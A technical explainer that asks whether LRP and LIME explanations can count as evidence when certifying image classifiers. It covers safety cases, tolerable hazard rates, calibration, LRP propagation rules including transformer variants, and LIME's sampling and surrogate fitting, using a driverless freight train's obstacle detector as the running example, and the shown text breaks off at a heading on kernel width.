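# Can LRP and LIME Explanations Serve as Evidence in the Safety Certification of Image Classifiers?

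## What a safety certifier needs to know about an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) are methods for explaining a classifier's output by scoring how much each part of the picture contributed to it. In safety certification, an assessor uses evidence from the developer to decide whether a system is safe enough for a stated use.

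Safety certifiers have to assess image classifiers because engineers want neural networks to do tasks such as watching a railway track for obstacles. In conventional software, a programmer writes down what the program should do, and an assessor can check the program against that text. A neural network learns its behaviour from training data, which determine a very large number of parameters that no developer sets by hand. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* that nobody can guarantee such a network will behave as intended in every situation. Certifiers therefore need other evidence, and explanations are one candidate.

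### From pixels to a decision

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. As *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes, each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on labelled examples are mostly right.

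Their worked example is small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

Suppose the inputs are the brightness of two pixels, 0.2 and 0.1, and the outputs stand for "obstacle" and "no obstacle". The first hidden layer gives 0.3 and 0.1, the second gives 0.6 and 0, and the outputs are 0.6 and −1.2. These last two numbers are the class scores, or logits, which can be negative and have no fixed range.

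The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. It divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials, so the softmax value for "obstacle" is exp(0.6) / (exp(0.6) + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.86, which leaves 0.14 for "no obstacle". The usual decision rule picks the class with the larger value. Softmax values look like probabilities because the formula makes them sum to one, but they can rise without anyone checking the classifier's answers against the truth. For example, doubling the brightness of both pixels doubles both scores and raises the softmax value for "obstacle" to 0.97.

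An attribution method such as LRP or LIME takes an image and a class and scores each pixel or region for its contribution to that class's output. Colouring the image by these scores produces a heatmap. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce ten heatmaps for a handwritten 8, one for each digit the network could have chosen, made with another attribution method, integrated gradients. Red marks pixels that counted towards the digit, and blue marks pixels that counted against it.

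### A freight train with nobody on board

A driverless freight train designed by a group at the University of Bremen and the Technical University of Denmark is a concrete example of the certifier's problem. The published design is a thought experiment about whether an assessor could and should certify such a train. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) describes it at length, and *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) describes it more briefly.

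Driverless metros have run for decades (one Paris line since 1998), but on track that the public cannot enter. The freight train would use ordinary European lines, where a person, a fallen tree or a car on a closed level crossing may be in the way. The signalling system already keeps other trains off its route, so the detector only has to find things that should not be on the track. The design is limited to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure figures for camera-based detection on faster trains.

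Cameras feed an obstacle detector, which signals to the train's control unit whether something is on the track and how far away it is. The control unit then selects either the service brakes or the emergency brakes. That unit is conventional software, and existing railway standards cover it. Machine learning is used only to classify camera images as "obstacle" or "no obstacle".

The detector's two possible errors have very different consequences. If it signals an obstacle on an empty track (a false positive), the train brakes unnecessarily and loses time. If it signals "no obstacle" when one is present (a false negative), nothing triggers the brakes, and this is the hazard that Peleska and colleagues analyse.

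### Safety cases and tolerable rates

For certification, the developer writes a document called a safety case, or assurance case. Schnitzer and colleagues, who apply the idea to a driverless regional train, use the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1. A safety case contains a top-level claim, an argument for it, the supporting evidence, and the assumptions, which are stated explicitly so that an auditor can challenge them. For the freight train, the top-level claim might be that the detector misses obstacles rarely enough on the lines where the train is allowed to run.

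"The lines where it may run" means the operational design domain. Peleska and colleagues quote the definition in ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products: "The set of environments and situations the item is to operate within." The domain includes scenery (stations, tunnels, level crossings), conditions such as weather and light, and moving elements, which for this train are the obstacles. Any claim about errors depends on this domain, because the failure rate in a tunnel may differ from the rate measured on open track at noon.

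A certifier needs a figure for "rarely enough". Railway News' *EN 50129* (2026), a trade-press guide to the European standard for signalling hardware, defines the tolerable hazard rate as the highest permissible rate of dangerous failures per hour for a safety function. For the freight train's detector, that rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one missed obstacle in ten million hours of operation. A single train running day and night would take more than 1,100 years to accumulate those hours, and a fleet of a thousand would take about fourteen months.

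Railway engineers group such rates into safety integrity levels from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. They divide the tolerable rate of a hazard among the functions that could cause it and then read the level from a table, as the older guide *Railway applications* describes. The level also determines how strictly the developer must guard against design mistakes. Gleirscher and colleagues justify a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to level 3, by arguing that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. Peleska and colleagues add an exception for trains carrying dangerous goods, which would need a driver on board.

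The figure comes from earlier analyses of train automation, because the railway standards of the time set no rate for driverless obstacle detection. It agrees with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015), which sets a design target of 10⁻⁷ failures per operating hour where a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one. Where many people could die, the target is 10⁻⁹. In both cases, the developer must demonstrate that the system meets the target.

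A neural network's failure rate is hard to demonstrate because its mistakes are systematic, unlike the failure of a relay that wears out. The European Commission defines a systematic failure as one that occurs repeatedly under some particular combination of inputs or conditions. A misclassification fits this definition because a network whose training is finished gives the same wrong answer every time it is given the same image. The element of chance is in which images the train happens to encounter.

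The residual error probability is the chance that the finished classifier makes a safety-critical error on an input from its intended use. For the train, it is the chance that the classifier outputs "no obstacle" when the image contains one. This probability is per image, while the tolerable hazard rate is in failures per hour, so a risk calculation has to relate the two, taking redundant detectors into account.

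Testers estimate the residual error probability from a sample because they cannot read it directly from the network. Suppose they run the detector on 1,000 fresh images, 300 of which contain an obstacle, and it misses 12 of the 300. The estimate is 4%, but the true probability may be higher. A cautious certifier therefore asks for an upper confidence limit, a value that the true probability lies below with a stated confidence. By the formula that Peleska and colleagues use, the limit here is about 7.7% at 99.9% confidence. If testers repeated the test many times with new images, a limit calculated this way would be too low about once in a thousand repetitions. Testing more images brings the limit closer to the estimate.

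### Calibration, and three numbers that are easy to confuse

The softmax value seems to offer a short cut. If the network attaches 0.99 to an answer, perhaps the chance of error is 1%. Whether that holds is a question of calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it by frequency: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Checking this takes labelled images. The tester groups the predictions by softmax value and counts the correct ones in each group. For the 1,000 images of the imaginary test, the counts might be these:

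| Softmax value of the chosen answer | Images | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.70 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| about 0.90 | 200 | 170 | 0.85 |
| about 0.99 | 700 | 679 | 0.97 |
| All | 1,000 | 909 | 0.909 |

This detector is overconfident in every row. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between stated and observed values, weighted by the number of images in each row. Here it is 0.034.

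An image in the row at 0.99 has a softmax value of 0.99, which the network computes from the image alone. Its calibrated probability is 0.97, the share of correct answers among images with a similar softmax value. Calculating that share required 700 labelled images. The residual error probability, estimated above at 4%, describes the detector over its whole domain rather than any single image.

Calibrated probabilities give some information about the error rate, because their average over the test equals the overall accuracy of 90.9%. But the 91 errors include 79 false alarms and 12 missed obstacles, and only the missed obstacles count towards the hazard. Good calibration also does not imply few errors. A detector that answered "no obstacle" to every image with a confidence of 0.70 would be right on 700 of the 1,000 test images, so it would be perfectly calibrated on this test, but it would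 miss all 300 obstacles.

The reverse also happens in real networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared several on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had a calibration error of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, at 0.038. A simple correction called temperature scaling then reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016. It divides all class scores by one constant, chosen using labelled images, before the softmax step. In the two-pixel network above, a constant of 2 would lower the softmax value from 0.86 to 0.71. The order of the scores stays the same, so the network gives the same answers and makes the same mistakes.

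The direction of miscalibration has changed. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported families of networks that were both accurate and well calibrated, and Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt and other recent models tend to be underconfident on familiar data. A certifier therefore cannot assume that a classifier is overconfident or underconfident and has to measure its calibration.

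The measurement also holds only for images like those in the test. Hekler and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet photographs with increasing severity, and at the two highest levels every repair they tried left a recent model called EVA worse calibrated than no repair. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as a new scanner or a new location. Methods that improved calibration after the change often made it worse on the original kind of data. For the train, probabilities calibrated on summer images may therefore be unreliable when it snows.

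Calibrated probabilities are still useful, mostly while a system is running. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when the network has low confidence about whether there is an obstruction. But the certifier has to decide before the car's first journey, and for that needs the error rate over the domain.

### Two kinds of evidence

Quantitative evidence is a number that enters the risk calculation and changes its result, such as an upper confidence limit on missed obstacles. Qualitative evidence is a finding that supports or defeats a step in the safety argument. The train's safety case needs both. Peleska and colleagues first evaluate qualitatively the conditions under which certification is feasible, and Gleirscher and colleagues hold that a real certification must add a probabilistic risk analysis.

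Many numerical results still count as qualitative evidence in this sense. Schnitzer and colleagues break a safety case down into requirements that the evidence either meets or fails. Some requirements set a threshold on a metric. For a network that marks the rails in an image, the metric might be the overlap between the marked area and the true one, divided by the total area the two cover. Other requirements rest on judgement, such as approval by a set number of independent experts of the reasons for a design choice. An overlap score that passes its threshold can support the argument, but it does not by itself give a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence in the safety of the whole system.

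Qualitative findings can still affect how far a numerical estimate can be trusted. The 4% estimate depends on the test images being representative of the domain. If an auditor discovers that every obstacle image was taken on a sunny afternoon, the estimate doesn't cover night running, even though the arithmetic is correct. Peleska and colleagues, following ANSI/UL 4600, go further and count a correct answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason. For example, a network that recognises a hat because there is a face underneath might miss a hat lying on a table.

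LRP and LIME also produce numbers, one for each pixel or region of a single image. A certifier would want to know whether these numbers, or anything computed from them, can serve as the residual error probability or help bound it. If heatmaps are qualitative evidence instead, the certifier needs to know which steps of a safety case they can support or defeat, and how reliably they show what the network computed.

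## How layer-wise relevance propagation divides a class score among pixels

LRP works backwards from a classifier's class score. It divides the score among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the layer below, and continues until every pixel has a number. Sebastian Bach and five colleagues published the method in 2015. It requires the network's weights and the value of every neuron for the image in question, so an assessor cannot apply it to a product that does not expose them. Producing a heatmap takes about as much computing as one backward pass through the network. Samek, Arras and colleagues report rates of hundreds of heatmaps per second on graphics processors in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

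LRP normally starts from the score before the softmax step, for a class the user chooses. If the freight train's detector missed a fallen tree, an engineer could start from the "no obstacle" score to see which pixels supported the wrong answer. Starting from the "obstacle" score would show whether the tree's pixels contributed to that score.

### The basic rule

Before ReLU, a neuron's value is a weighted sum of the values below it. The basic rule divides the neuron's relevance, meaning its share of the class score, in the same proportions as that sum. Write aⱼ for the value of neuron j, wⱼₖ for the weight that connects it to neuron k in the layer above, and R for relevance:

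Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

The fraction is the share of neuron k's sum that comes from neuron j. The outer sum adds up the relevance neuron j receives from all the neurons it feeds. A neuron receives no relevance if its value is zero or all its outgoing weights are zero.

Here is a network with two pixels, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1
- score = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5

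h₁ contributed 6 to the score of 5 and h₂ contributed −1, so their relevances are 6 and −1. One third of h₁'s value came from x₁ and two thirds from x₂, so x₁ gets 2 of the 6 and x₂ gets 4. The value of h₂ is 1, the sum of 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so dividing its relevance of −1 in the same proportions gives −2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. In total, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 5.

The relevances sum to 5 at every layer because each neuron's fractions sum to one. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, prove this conservation property in one line by swapping the order of two sums.

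x₁ receives zero relevance even though the network uses it, because it raises both h₁ and h₂ and the two effects on the score cancel. For images close to this one, the score is 2.5x₂. In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule always multiplies each pixel's value by the local slope of the score. The result does not predict how the score would change if the pixel were set to 0. Here, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score to 4, because h₂ cannot fall below zero and the two effects no longer cancel.

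### Other rules, other heatmaps

LRP can also divide the same score using only the positive contributions. Only h₁ raised the score at the output, so it gets all 5. Its inputs contributed in the ratio 1 to 2, so x₁ gets 1.67 and x₂ gets 3.33, which also sum to 5. The same prediction now has two different heatmaps, and conservation gives no reason to prefer either because both satisfy it.

Researchers added further rules because the basic rule has two problems. In deep networks, the slope of the score fluctuates wildly between neighbouring inputs, which is called gradient shattering, and this makes the basic rule's heatmaps speckled. The second problem occurs when a neuron's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. The rule's denominator is then close to zero, so the inputs get very large relevances of opposite sign.

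The epsilon rule keeps denominators away from zero by adding a small constant ε with the same sign as the sum. Neurons with weak or contradictory inputs then pass on less relevance. The constant absorbs the difference, so the pixel relevances no longer sum exactly to the score.

For the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, Samek and colleagues recommend rules that favour positive contributions, because each pixel's own positive or negative effect is hard to identify in these layers. The gamma rule replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and zero otherwise. At γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule.

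The alpha-beta rule handles the two signs separately:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ(aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ − β(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / Σᵢ(aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻) Rₖ, with α − β = 1

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule, and higher values of α produce more negative relevance. On a network for handwritten digits, Montavon and colleagues found no negative relevance at α = 1. It made up 5% of the total at α = 2 and 30% at α = 3, where it appeared in seemingly random places. They preferred α = 2 for the digits, but α = 1 had proved more stable for the much deeper GoogleNet.

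The input layer needs its own rule because pixel values, unlike the outputs of hidden ReLU neurons, can be negative, depending on how the developer rescales the image. The basic rule would also give no relevance to a black pixel stored as zero, even if the classifier relied on its darkness to detect an obstacle such as a black suitcase. The input-layer rule therefore uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can have, l and h. It replaces the contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ with xᵢwᵢⱼ − lwᵢⱼ⁺ − hwᵢⱼ⁻, where w⁻ is the negative part of the weight. A dark pixel then receives relevance if a bright one would have suppressed the neuron.

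Applied to the two-pixel network, the rules give these results:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 (unusually large) | 0.35 | 3.72 | 4.07 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 0.64 | 4.36 | 5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.21 | 3.79 | 5 |
| Positive-only | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 at the output, positive-only below | −1.67 | 6.67 | 5 |
| Basic at the output, input-layer rule below (pixels from 0 to 4) | 1.33 | 3.67 | 5 |

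The network, image and score are the same in every row, but the rule determines whether x₁ counts for the class, against it or not at all.

### What deep Taylor decomposition justifies

Deep Taylor decomposition is the usual theoretical defence of these rules. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a linear function around a reference point. If the original function is zero at that point, the expansion splits its value into one term per input, which is the input's difference from its reference value times the function's slope with respect to that input.

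Applying a Taylor expansion to a whole network in one step works badly. When Montavon and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, negative relevance made up 38% of the total, far more than the share of pixels that are actually evidence against the digit. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands one neuron at a time, because each neuron's function is simple, and the choice of reference point determines the propagation rule.

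For example, the neuron h₂ has the value 2x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is 1 at the image (1, 2). With the all-black image (0, 0) as the reference point, the expansion gives 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, as the basic rule does. If we instead lower only x₁, the input that excites the neuron, until h₂ reaches zero, the reference point is (0.5, 2). The expansion then gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, as the positive-only rule does.

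Both expansions are exact, so the choice between them is a matter of preference. Montavon and colleagues sensibly prefer the nearer reference point because a black image has too little in common with the picture being explained. Their derivation of the positive-only rule also assumes that biases are zero or negative and that each neuron's relevance is roughly its value times a constant. They advise developers to constrain the biases during training, but an assessor who receives a finished network cannot do this.

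So the theory shows which assumptions lie behind a rule, but not which rule is right. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation. They suggest trying combinations of rules and keeping the best when heatmap quality can be measured for a given task, which makes the result depend on how quality is measured.

### What the numbers are

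A pixel's relevance is the amount of the network's class score that the chosen rules assign to it. A relevance of 0.3 means 0.3 units of that score, and these units have no fixed scale.

Summing the relevance of all pixels in a region gives that region's share of the score, so an engineer could compare the shares of an "obstacle" score assigned to the rails and to the embankment. Researchers have used such sums to measure how much a classifier relies on an object's surroundings.

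The pixels' relevance rarely adds up to the whole score, because most networks have biases, which are constants that a neuron adds to its sum whatever the image contains. If the output of the two-pixel network has a bias of 1, the score becomes 6. The basic rule assigns 1 to the bias, and the pixels still get 0 and 5. With a bias of −1, the score is 4, but the pixels still sum to 5. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to handle the bias. It can be counted as an extra neuron that keeps its relevance, have its relevance spread evenly over the inputs, or be left out of the calculation. This choice also alters the heatmap, so a statement such as "70% of the score came from the track" means little until the developer says which option was used.

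### Choosing rules by layer

The first users of LRP applied one rule throughout a network. By 2019 many had moved to a composite of the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers near the output, the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers, and either the pixel-range rule above or a "flat" rule at the input. The flat rule spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over all its inputs. Users of the composite had judged its results by eye. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, were the first to measure whether it was better.

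They used two networks and two photograph collections in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Their measure was the share of positive relevance that fell inside the box. This makes sense only if the networks really rely on the objects, so they first covered up either the object or its surroundings. Covering the object lowered the class score more. These are the average shares for objects that fill at most a quarter of the image, the hardest case and the one closest to a distant obstacle on a track:

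| Rules | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite (α = 2, flat rule at the input) | 0.307 | 0.397 |
| Basic rule in every layer | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Positive-only rule in every layer | 0.163 | 0.306 |
| Equal relevance for every pixel | 0.100 | 0.128 |

The composite beat both uniform settings on both networks, but the two uniform settings ranked in opposite order on the two networks. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to a different weakness in each rule. The basic rule suffers more from gradient shattering on VGG-16, which is the deeper network. The positive-only rule tends to highlight whatever activates the network, regardless of class, and Pascal VOC images often contain objects of several classes. In a picture of a dog and a cat, that rule marked much the same areas for "Bernese Mountain Dog" as for "Tiger Cat". An assessor using it to find out why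 a detector answered "no obstacle" might therefore get nearly the same heatmap as for "obstacle".

The alpha-beta rule assumes a positive class score, but class scores can be negative. Starting from a negative score can reverse the sign of every relevance value in the heatmap.

The study gives good reason to prefer the composite on convolutional networks, the type for which Peleska and colleagues worked out the train's error estimates. But its measure gives a high score to a heatmap that falls on the object, and the covering test shows only that the networks rely on objects on average. If a network recognised one image by its background, a correct heatmap of that image would score badly, and a certifier most needs to find such images. Checking whether a heatmap shows what the network used requires tests of faithfulness.

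### New rules for vision transformers

Many recent classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention updates each patch with a weighted average of information from the others. The network computes these weights from the image, whereas the basic LRP rule assumes fixed weights. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, notes that the standard LRP rules often fail on such networks.

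Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, analysed the slope-times-value method that matches the basic rule and traced the failure of conservation to attention and layer normalisation. Attention breaks conservation because the image affects the output in two ways, through the averaged values and through the averaging weights. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a set of values and divides by their spread. Its output hardly changes when all its inputs double, so the slope in that direction is almost zero. If the variance is 1 and the small constant in the denominator is 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance remains.

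They froze the attention weights and the divisor at their values for the given image. Both operations are then linear, so the ordinary rules apply, but the computation that determined which patches to attend to gets no relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues considered that drawback too serious. Their method, AttnLRP, splits relevance equally between the attention weights and the values they multiply, then traces the weights' half back through the softmax that produced them. Softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so AttnLRP lets a bias term absorb part of the relevance at that step. The researchers also used the gamma rule in vision transformers, whose heatmaps were noisier than those of language models.

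A transformer needs information about where each patch sits in the image, and many models supply it by adding a position code to the patch. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting LRP* that ignoring the relevance of these codes violates conservation, and they added rules to collect it. They compared their heatmaps with AttnLRP's on three sizes of a transformer called DeiT. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, the network kept its predicted class better using their heatmaps, by 3.97 points on average. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, AttnLRP did better in half the comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. Their final heatmap adds up only positive relevances, so it need not sum to the class score, even though the underlying rules conserve relevance.

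The other gap concerns multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the function x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. If a program multiplies x₁ by x₂ first and then by x₃, AttnLRP's equal split gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, so the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If the program multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, they get 12, 6 and 6, even though both programs return the same answer for every input. The paper reports the same effect in small attention networks for handwritten digits, where reordering the multiplications changed the relevances. This matters for certification because a software update that leaves every classification unchanged could still change the heatmaps in the safety case.

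Work from 2026 has partly returned to freezing the attention weights and normalisation statistics, as Ali and colleagues did. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), a new method called DAVE does this. *HiLRP* (2026), by Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, does the same for transformers that merge neighbouring patches or restrict attention to small windows. It sorts the networks' operations into four types (linear maps, products, normalisations and rearrangements) and applies one rule to each. In its comparison, freezing the attention weights preserved 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's treatment, but AttnLRP's treatment located objects better on one standard transformer.

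Nishankar and colleagues' most useful result for an assessor is that heatmaps can look right when they are wrong. They applied AttnLRP to five of the newer networks without adding rules for the new operations. The pixel relevances summed to zero on four of the networks and to 3.08 times the class score on the fifth. Yet the most relevant pixel still lay on the object in 80% to 98% of the images, because a heatmap that sums to zero still has a most relevant pixel. With the new rules, the pixel relevances summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the class score, depending on the network. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the gamma rule in the first layers and claim exact conservation only for the operations after those layers. They set γ to 0.25 for most layers and acknowledge that the heatmap depends on this value, which the theory does not determine.

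A developer who submits LRP heatmaps of a vision transformer should therefore supply the propagation rules, the value of γ, and the sum of the relevances next to the class score. The sum takes one line of code to compute and would have exposed all five faulty cases.

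## How LIME fits a simple model around one image

Unlike LRP, LIME needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs. It hides different parts of an image, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME for text, tables and images.

### From masked images to coefficients

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the steps that the standard software follows for an image:

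1. A segmentation algorithm called quickshift groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels, about 60 on average for their photographs.
2. The program makes 1,000 altered copies of the image. In each copy, every superpixel has an even chance of being on or off. A superpixel that is off loses its detail and takes on its own average colour.
3. The classifier processes each copy, and the program records the softmax value for the class under study.
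4. Each copy gets a weight that depends on how much of the original image remains in it.
5. A weighted linear regression predicts the recorded values from the on-off pattern. This regression is the surrogate model.
6. The program highlights the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

Write zᵢⱼ = 1 if superpixel j is on in copy i and 0 if it is off, f(xᵢ) for the classifier's output on that copy, and πᵢ for the copy's weight. LIME looks for the intercept w₀ and the coefficients wⱼ that minimise

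Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ)² + Ω(w)

The first term is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of the classifier and the surrogate. The second, Ω, penalises complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a sparse model, one with few non-zero coefficients, so they first selected a fixed number of superpixels (ten in their photographic example) and then fitted coefficients to those alone. The standard software instead uses ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients slightly but keeps them all, and then displays only a few of them.

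The weights come from a kernel, a function that falls as the distance from the original image grows:

πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / σ²)

Here D is the distance and σ is the kernel width. The software puts 2σ² in the denominator, sets σ to 0.25, and defines D as 1 minus the square root of the share of superpixels left on. The untouched image then has a weight of 1, a copy with half its superpixels on has a weight of 0.50, and a copy with none on has a weight of 0.0003.

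LIME's software makes very few altered copies that are close to the original image, despite the "local" in the method's name. With 60 superpixels, nine copies in ten have between 24 and 36 switched off. Only about one run in fifteen would include a copy with at least three quarters of its superpixels on. The surrogate therefore mostly approximates how the classifier behaves when about half the picture is missing.

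### An example with two superpixels

Suppose the freight train's camera photographs a fallen tree, and the segmentation produces just two superpixels, one for the obstacle and one for the background. Only four copies are possible. If they all have equal weight and we leave out the penalty term, the regression gives these values for the class "obstacle":

| Obstacle | Background | Classifier | Surrogate |
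|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.9 | 0.925 |
| on | off | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| off | on | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| off | off | 0.1 | 0.125 |

With equal weights, a superpixel's coefficient is the average output with it on minus the average with it off. The coefficient is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 for the obstacle and 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 for the background, so LIME would highlight the obstacle. The intercept, 0.125, is the surrogate's value when both superpixels are off.

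The surrogate misses every value by 0.025 because the two effects are not additive. Switching the background on raises the output by 0.2 when the obstacle is hidden but by only 0.1 when it is visible. A linear model can give the background only one weight, so it uses the average, 0.15.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in real photographs. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) explained a picture that a network had classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. The two most important superpixels had coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first visible, the probability was still 77%, and adding the second raised it to only 81%.

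### What R² and a confidence interval describe

R² measures how closely the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs on the altered copies. It is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the surrogate's squared errors to the sum of the squared deviations of the classifier's outputs from their average. In the example, these sums are 0.0025 and 0.4475, so R² is 0.99.

The calculation does not use the true content of the photograph. If the "fallen tree" were a shadow on an empty track, the classifier would be wrong, but the four outputs and the R² of 0.99 would be the same.

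Real images rarely give such a close fit. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports average R² values of about 0.43 to 0.60 for LIME across six types of network that rate how authentic a picture looks. The paper warns that coefficients from a poor fit cannot serve as explanations, because they describe a surrogate that does not behave like the network. Even when R² reached 0.6 to 0.7, for a combination of 60 networks, LIME's maps correlated only moderately (0.5 to 0.6) with maps made by masking patches and measuring the effect directly.

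A regression can also give a confidence interval for each coefficient. If LIME drew 1,000 random copies in the two-superpixel example, again with equal weights, the 95% interval for the obstacle's coefficient would run from about 0.647 to 0.653. Over many repeated runs, about 95% of such intervals would contain the coefficient that unlimited sampling would give. With 100,000 copies, the interval would be ten times narrower.

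This interval covers only the variation from random sampling. With the software's default kernel, the copy with both superpixels off has almost no weight, and the coefficients change to 0.60 for the obstacle and 0.10 for the background. The new obstacle coefficient lies far outside the old interval. R² also rises to almost exactly 1, because the kernel gives so little weight to the copy that the surrogate predicts badly. For that copy, the surrogate now predicts 0.2, while the classifier returns 0.1.

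### What more samples cure

An image divided into 60 superpixels has more than 10¹⁸ possible on-off patterns. A standard LIME run samples 1,000 of them, and another run samples a different 1,000. The worse the linear model fits, the more its coefficients depend on which patterns LIME samples. If the superpixels' effects on the output simply added up, an ordinary regression would recover the same coefficients from any sufficiently varied sample.

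Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to this noise, but later measurements on photographs found it less so. In *SLICE*, Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024) ran LIME repeatedly on a picture of a cat. Some superpixels were among the five strongest in favour of the class in one run but counted against it in another.

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients approach fixed limits as the number of copies grows. The theorem is of little help in choosing that number, because the sample size it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and contains a factor of exp(4/σ²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width. Convergence is much faster in practice. On handwritten digits and simple artificial models, 1,000 copies gave coefficients close to the theoretical limit.

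They also worked out the limit itself. For a very wide kernel, which gives all copies equal weight, the coefficient of superpixel j is

wⱼ = 2 (E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f])

where E[f] is the classifier's average output over all copies and E[f | zⱼ = 1] is the average over copies with superpixel j on. For the fallen tree this is 2 × (0.85 − 0.525) = 0.65, as before.

The other test case is a detector that returns 1 if every part of a certain shape is visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel correctly gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape extends over p superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, so an obstacle cut into four pieces would have four coefficients of about 0.125. If all samples were weighted equally, R² would be 1 for an obstacle in one piece, 0.67 for two pieces and 0.27 for four. More samples would not raise the lower values,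 because a sum of separate effects cannot represent a detector that requires every piece to be visible.

Such detectors also make sampling inefficient. One that needs ten superpixels responds to one copy in 1,024, so a standard run would contain about one positive response. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) trace some inadequate explanations to this kind of gap in the sampled outputs, which can make it impossible to fit a linear model. To fix this, they divide the possible copies into groups, sample each group separately, and correct the regression for the uneven sampling.

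### Kernel width

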